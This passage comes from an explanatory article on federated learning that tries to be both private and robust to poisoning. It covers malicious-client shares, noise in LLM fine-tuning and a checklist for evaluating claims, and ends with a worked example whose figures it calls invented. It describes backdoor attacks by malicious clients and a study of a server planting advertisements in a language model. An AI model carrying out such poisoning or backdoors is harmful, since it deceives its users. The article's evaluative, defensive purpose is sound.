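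*BadSampler* (2024) responded to the 2021 challenge with an attack tested within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues had called practical. *XFED* (2026) still estimates that a successful attack on a real system needs around 20% of clients to be malicious, and notes that emulators make fake clients fairly cheap. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends on how well the operator verifies devices. An operator that cannot rule out fake clients should plan for more than 10%.

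When the clients are organisations, a single malicious one can be a large share of the total, such as 10% in a consortium of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered such attacks unlikely because members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. These safeguards make an attack less likely, but they do not reduce the damage if someone breaks into one hospital's server. Tests with 10–20% malicious clients are reasonable for a consortium of this size that wants to withstand one or two compromised members.

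The experiments omit much of what a real deployment involves, even one among hospitals. Most divide MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a similar dataset among simulated clients. The number of clients ranges from 7 in Boudou and colleagues' generalisation experiments to 120 in Li and colleagues' concealment experiments. Stated ε values range from about 0.1 to 85 and often apply to a single record, whereas Gboard's apply to all of a device's data.

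### Noise in large language models

Gboard's models are tiny by current standards. The largest model Daly and colleagues had trained in the new system had 10 million parameters, and they expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues studied client-added noise at a larger scale in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (June 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Four clients clipped their updates to length 5 and added Gaussian noise. Training remained stable up to a noise multiplier of 0.0001, but already suffered badly at 0.0005.

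Even the stable setting made the answers worse. Another language model graded them from 0 to 10, and the average fell from 7.69 to 3.69 with no attack. When the clients trained only a smaller set of added parameters, the average fell from 7.46 to 3.85. The study does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the clipping.

Such a small multiplier can do harm because the model is so large. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.0005, but √d is about 89,000, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 45, nine times that of the longest update that clipping allows. Averaging over four clients only halves that length.

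Noise this small provides no meaningful privacy. A single update with a noise multiplier of 0.0001 has an ε of about 50 million. Zhu and colleagues describe the setting as a light perturbation rather than a practical privacy defence.

More clients and a trusted server would help a great deal. With a noise multiplier of 1, a trusted server would need about 20,000 clients per round to match the noise in this test's average, where the loss of quality was already large. The result therefore shows a risk for small groups of clients that fine-tune large models under local privacy, not a general limit on private language models.

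The attacker in this study is the server, which reconstructs training text from the clients' updates and uses it to plant advertisements in the finished model. The experiments indicate how much noise the training can tolerate, but they do not test attacks by malicious clients.

### Checking a combined claim

Official guidance covers both problems in general terms. Vassilev (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current terminology of the US standards agency for attacks and defences. According to NIST, it covers poisoning and privacy attacks, includes federated learning in its scope, and discusses the limits of existing defences. In a talk on the subject, Vassilev said that no system can maximise every desirable attribute at once, giving accuracy and robustness to attacks as an example. Organisations therefore have to set priorities for each use. To do that, they need to know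 what a system that claims to be both private and robust really achieves, and six checks go a long way:

1. Identify the protected unit and who the guarantee protects it from. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, protects each honest client's participation from other clients and from people who study the model, but trusts the server.
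2. Find ε for the whole run, including any trial runs on the same data. Xu and colleagues openly leave a modest amount of tuning out of their figures. *DP-Hype* (2025) describes a private alternative in which clients vote on the settings, with extra noise to make up for clients that add none.
3. Check whether the attackers skipped the privacy noise, imitated it or coordinated it. A defence can stop one of these and fail against another, as Li and colleagues found.
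4. Compare the retention rates for malicious and honest updates. A filter that keeps the same share of both has not identified anyone.
5. Look at accuracy without an attack, and compare it with a model trained without noise and with simple guessing.
6. Look for an attack designed by someone who knew the defence.

Suppose a paper reports a backdoor success rate of only 6% at ε = 0.5. In its experiment, fifty hospitals, ten of them malicious, train a model to sort skin photos into five diagnoses. The most common diagnosis accounts for 60% of cases. Each honest hospital adds noise to its updates, and training uses every photo in all 100 rounds. The results below are invented.

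| Test | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Kept: malicious / honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no filter, no attack | 91% | – | – |
| Noise and filter, no attack | 66% | – | – / 56% |
| Noise, no filter, attackers add noise | 68% | 45% | – |
| Noise and filter, attackers skip noise | 66% | 6% | 4% / 60% |
| Noise and filter, attackers add noise | 64% | 30% | 54% / 55% |

The reported ε = 0.5 applies to one photo in one round, at δ = 10⁻⁵. Over 100 rounds, tight accounting gives an ε of about 4.5. For a patient with five photos, the same noise gives an ε of about 35. If the developers also tried 20 combinations of settings in full runs, the server saw the messages from all of them, and ε for a single photo rises to about 30.

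The 6% success rate is for attackers who skipped the noise, and the filter caught them. When attackers added noise, their success rate was 30%. The filter kept about 5 of the 10 malicious updates and 22 of the 40 honest ones, so attackers still supplied about 20% of the updates that were averaged. Their share therefore doesn't explain the fall from 45% to 30%, which may reflect a slightly worse model or chance variation between runs.

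Without any attack, the private model is 66% accurate, only six points better than always choosing the most common diagnosis. The paper also doesn't test coordinated noise or any other attack adapted to the filter, so 30% may be far from the worst case. A fair version of the claim would be that, with a record-level ε of 4.5 before tuning, the filter stops attackers who skip the noise but not those who add it, and the model is barely useful.
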